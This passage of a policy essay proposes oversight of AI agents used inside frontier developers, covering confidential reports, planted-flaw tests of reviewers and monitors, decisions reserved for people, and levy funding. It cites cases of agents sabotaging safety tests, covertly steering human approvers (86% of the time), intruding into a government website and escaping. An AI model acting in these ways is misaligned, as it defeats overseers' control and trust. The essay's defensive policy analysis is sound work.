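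Pistillo and colleagues warn that an agent with aims its developers didn't intend could sabotage safety tests or influence the training of its successor, which might then share those aims and be better at hiding them. They present this cycle as a risk and not as something that has happened. They work for Apollo Research, which tests companies' monitoring systems and so stands to gain from more testing, but most of their figures come from the companies.

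Outsiders would find it hard to see such a problem developing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that public scrutiny can expose faults in a released model, while information about internal use becomes public only if the company chooses to disclose it. California's law and the European code require developers to report on internal use, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither specifies which facts to include.

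There isn't much time to fix this. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) quotes OpenAI's goal of having a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. A government with frontier developers on its territory could aim to have evidence before then:

| Date | Step | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Start confidential monthly reports by voluntary agreement | National AI standards body |
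| April 2027, then every three months | Test whether people and monitoring software catch planted flaws | Outside evaluators |
| July 2027 | Make the reports and tests compulsory, and reserve some decisions for people | Legislature |
| November 2027 | Publish a summary of the first three tests | National AI standards body |
| January 2028 | Decide whether to tighten, keep or loosen the limits | Regulator named in the law |
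| July 2029 | End the limits for developers that have passed their last four tests, and extend them by a year for the others | Automatic |

The reports would cover near misses, how long agents work without guidance, and the share of changes to the next model's training that a human expert reviews. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company publicly reported moving a lot of computing power to internal research, rivals could hurry to do the same. That is a good reason to send such details only to the government.

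The decisions reserved for people would include starting a large training run, deploying a new model inside the company and weakening the monitoring of agents. Human approval isn't enough, though, because people can be steered. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour 86% of the time. The evaluators should therefore also plant bad proposals among those sent to managers for approval.

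American regulators already require similar tests elsewhere. Airport screeners see images of fake weapons on their X-ray screens, and medical laboratories must analyse samples whose results the tester already knows. But AI companies' human reviewers, at 50 records a week, see only about 650 in three months, so the size of the test matters. Planting 300 flaws among those records, enough to rule out a miss rate above 1%, would take up almost half of the reviewers' work, while planting 60 would take less than a tenth. If the pass mark allowed one miss in 60, reviewers who miss 1% of flaws would pass about 88% of the time, and those who miss 10% would pass about 1%.

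Three findings would trigger action:

- If reviewers miss two or more of the 60 flaws, the company stops using agents to train or evaluate its next model until it passes a new test. Researchers may still run existing models in isolation to find out what went wrong.
- If an agent makes a decision reserved for people, the company reports it within a day and pauses that line of research while the evaluators investigate.
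- If the company takes more than an hour to stop a serious violation, it has to install automatic stops. In one incident at OpenAI, monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to end the run.

The standards body should hold the budget and fund it through a levy on developers. A levy of 0.01% of revenue would raise $5 million a year from a company with $50 billion in annual revenue.

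The plan works tolerably well in all three of Xavier's futures. If progress slows, companies lose little except staff time. If it continues at the present rate, three tests will be complete before OpenAI's target date. If it accelerates, three months between tests may be too long, so starting to use a new model inside the company should trigger another test. The plan is weakest on politics, because Congress may well miss the July date. In that case, New York's financial regulator, which can write detailed rules under the state's new law, might act sooner.

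A critic who takes catastrophe seriously could object that the plan has the wrong default, because companies keep taking the risk while evaluators measure the safeguards. In the earlier worked example, a pilot that risked the whole loss was worth less than allowing the technology with no pilot. This critic would bar agents from training and evaluation until a company had passed its first test. That would be safer and might delay companies by only a few months, so it would be the better plan if the governments of the main rivals agreed to it. A government acting alone would have to weigh the protection at home against the chance that a less careful developer abroad takes the lead.

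Someone more worried about competition would object to requiring human approval at all. Anthropic says its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people, so removing all the waiting could make them up to five times as fast. That is a strong incentive to remove people, but most of the waiting must be for routine instructions. Large training runs are rare, and if approving them took 1% of a project's time, dropping the approval would speed the project up by only about 1%.

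These tests have the same limits as the monitoring tests described earlier. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that human reviewers, like models, may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

### When the developers are elsewhere

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, but they still decide who may practise medicine and what public hospitals buy. A single state or small country could therefore carry out the prescription plan without help from the developer's government.

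A single state may have too few patients to detect rare harms, but it can pool its results with other states. Six states with 500 patients each could rule out a harm that affects more than one patient in 1,000, as long as they tested the same system and defined the harm in the same way. Fierce Healthcare reports that Texas and Wyoming have programmes similar to Utah's and that Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. These states could agree on common definitions before their pilots start. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah added pilots for acne treatment, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy in October. Utah could use common definitions across its own pilots too.

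A small country that can't send inspectors into a laboratory in San Francisco can require any developer selling to its government to provide copies of the safety reports it already files elsewhere. A company might leave a small market rather than write a new report, but it is less likely to leave if it only has to send an existing one. A country that can't handle confidential reports securely should ask for the redacted versions.

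Small countries can also collect evidence that developers don't control. Pistillo and colleagues list an incident in which an OpenAI agent intruded into an Australian government website. When agents escape, their victims have records of what happened, as Hugging Face did. A government could require its hospitals, banks and public agencies to report suspected attacks by AI agents and keep the logs, then share the findings with other countries. These reports would reveal only agents that had already escaped, and it might take time to identify the developer, but officials could compare them with the company's account.
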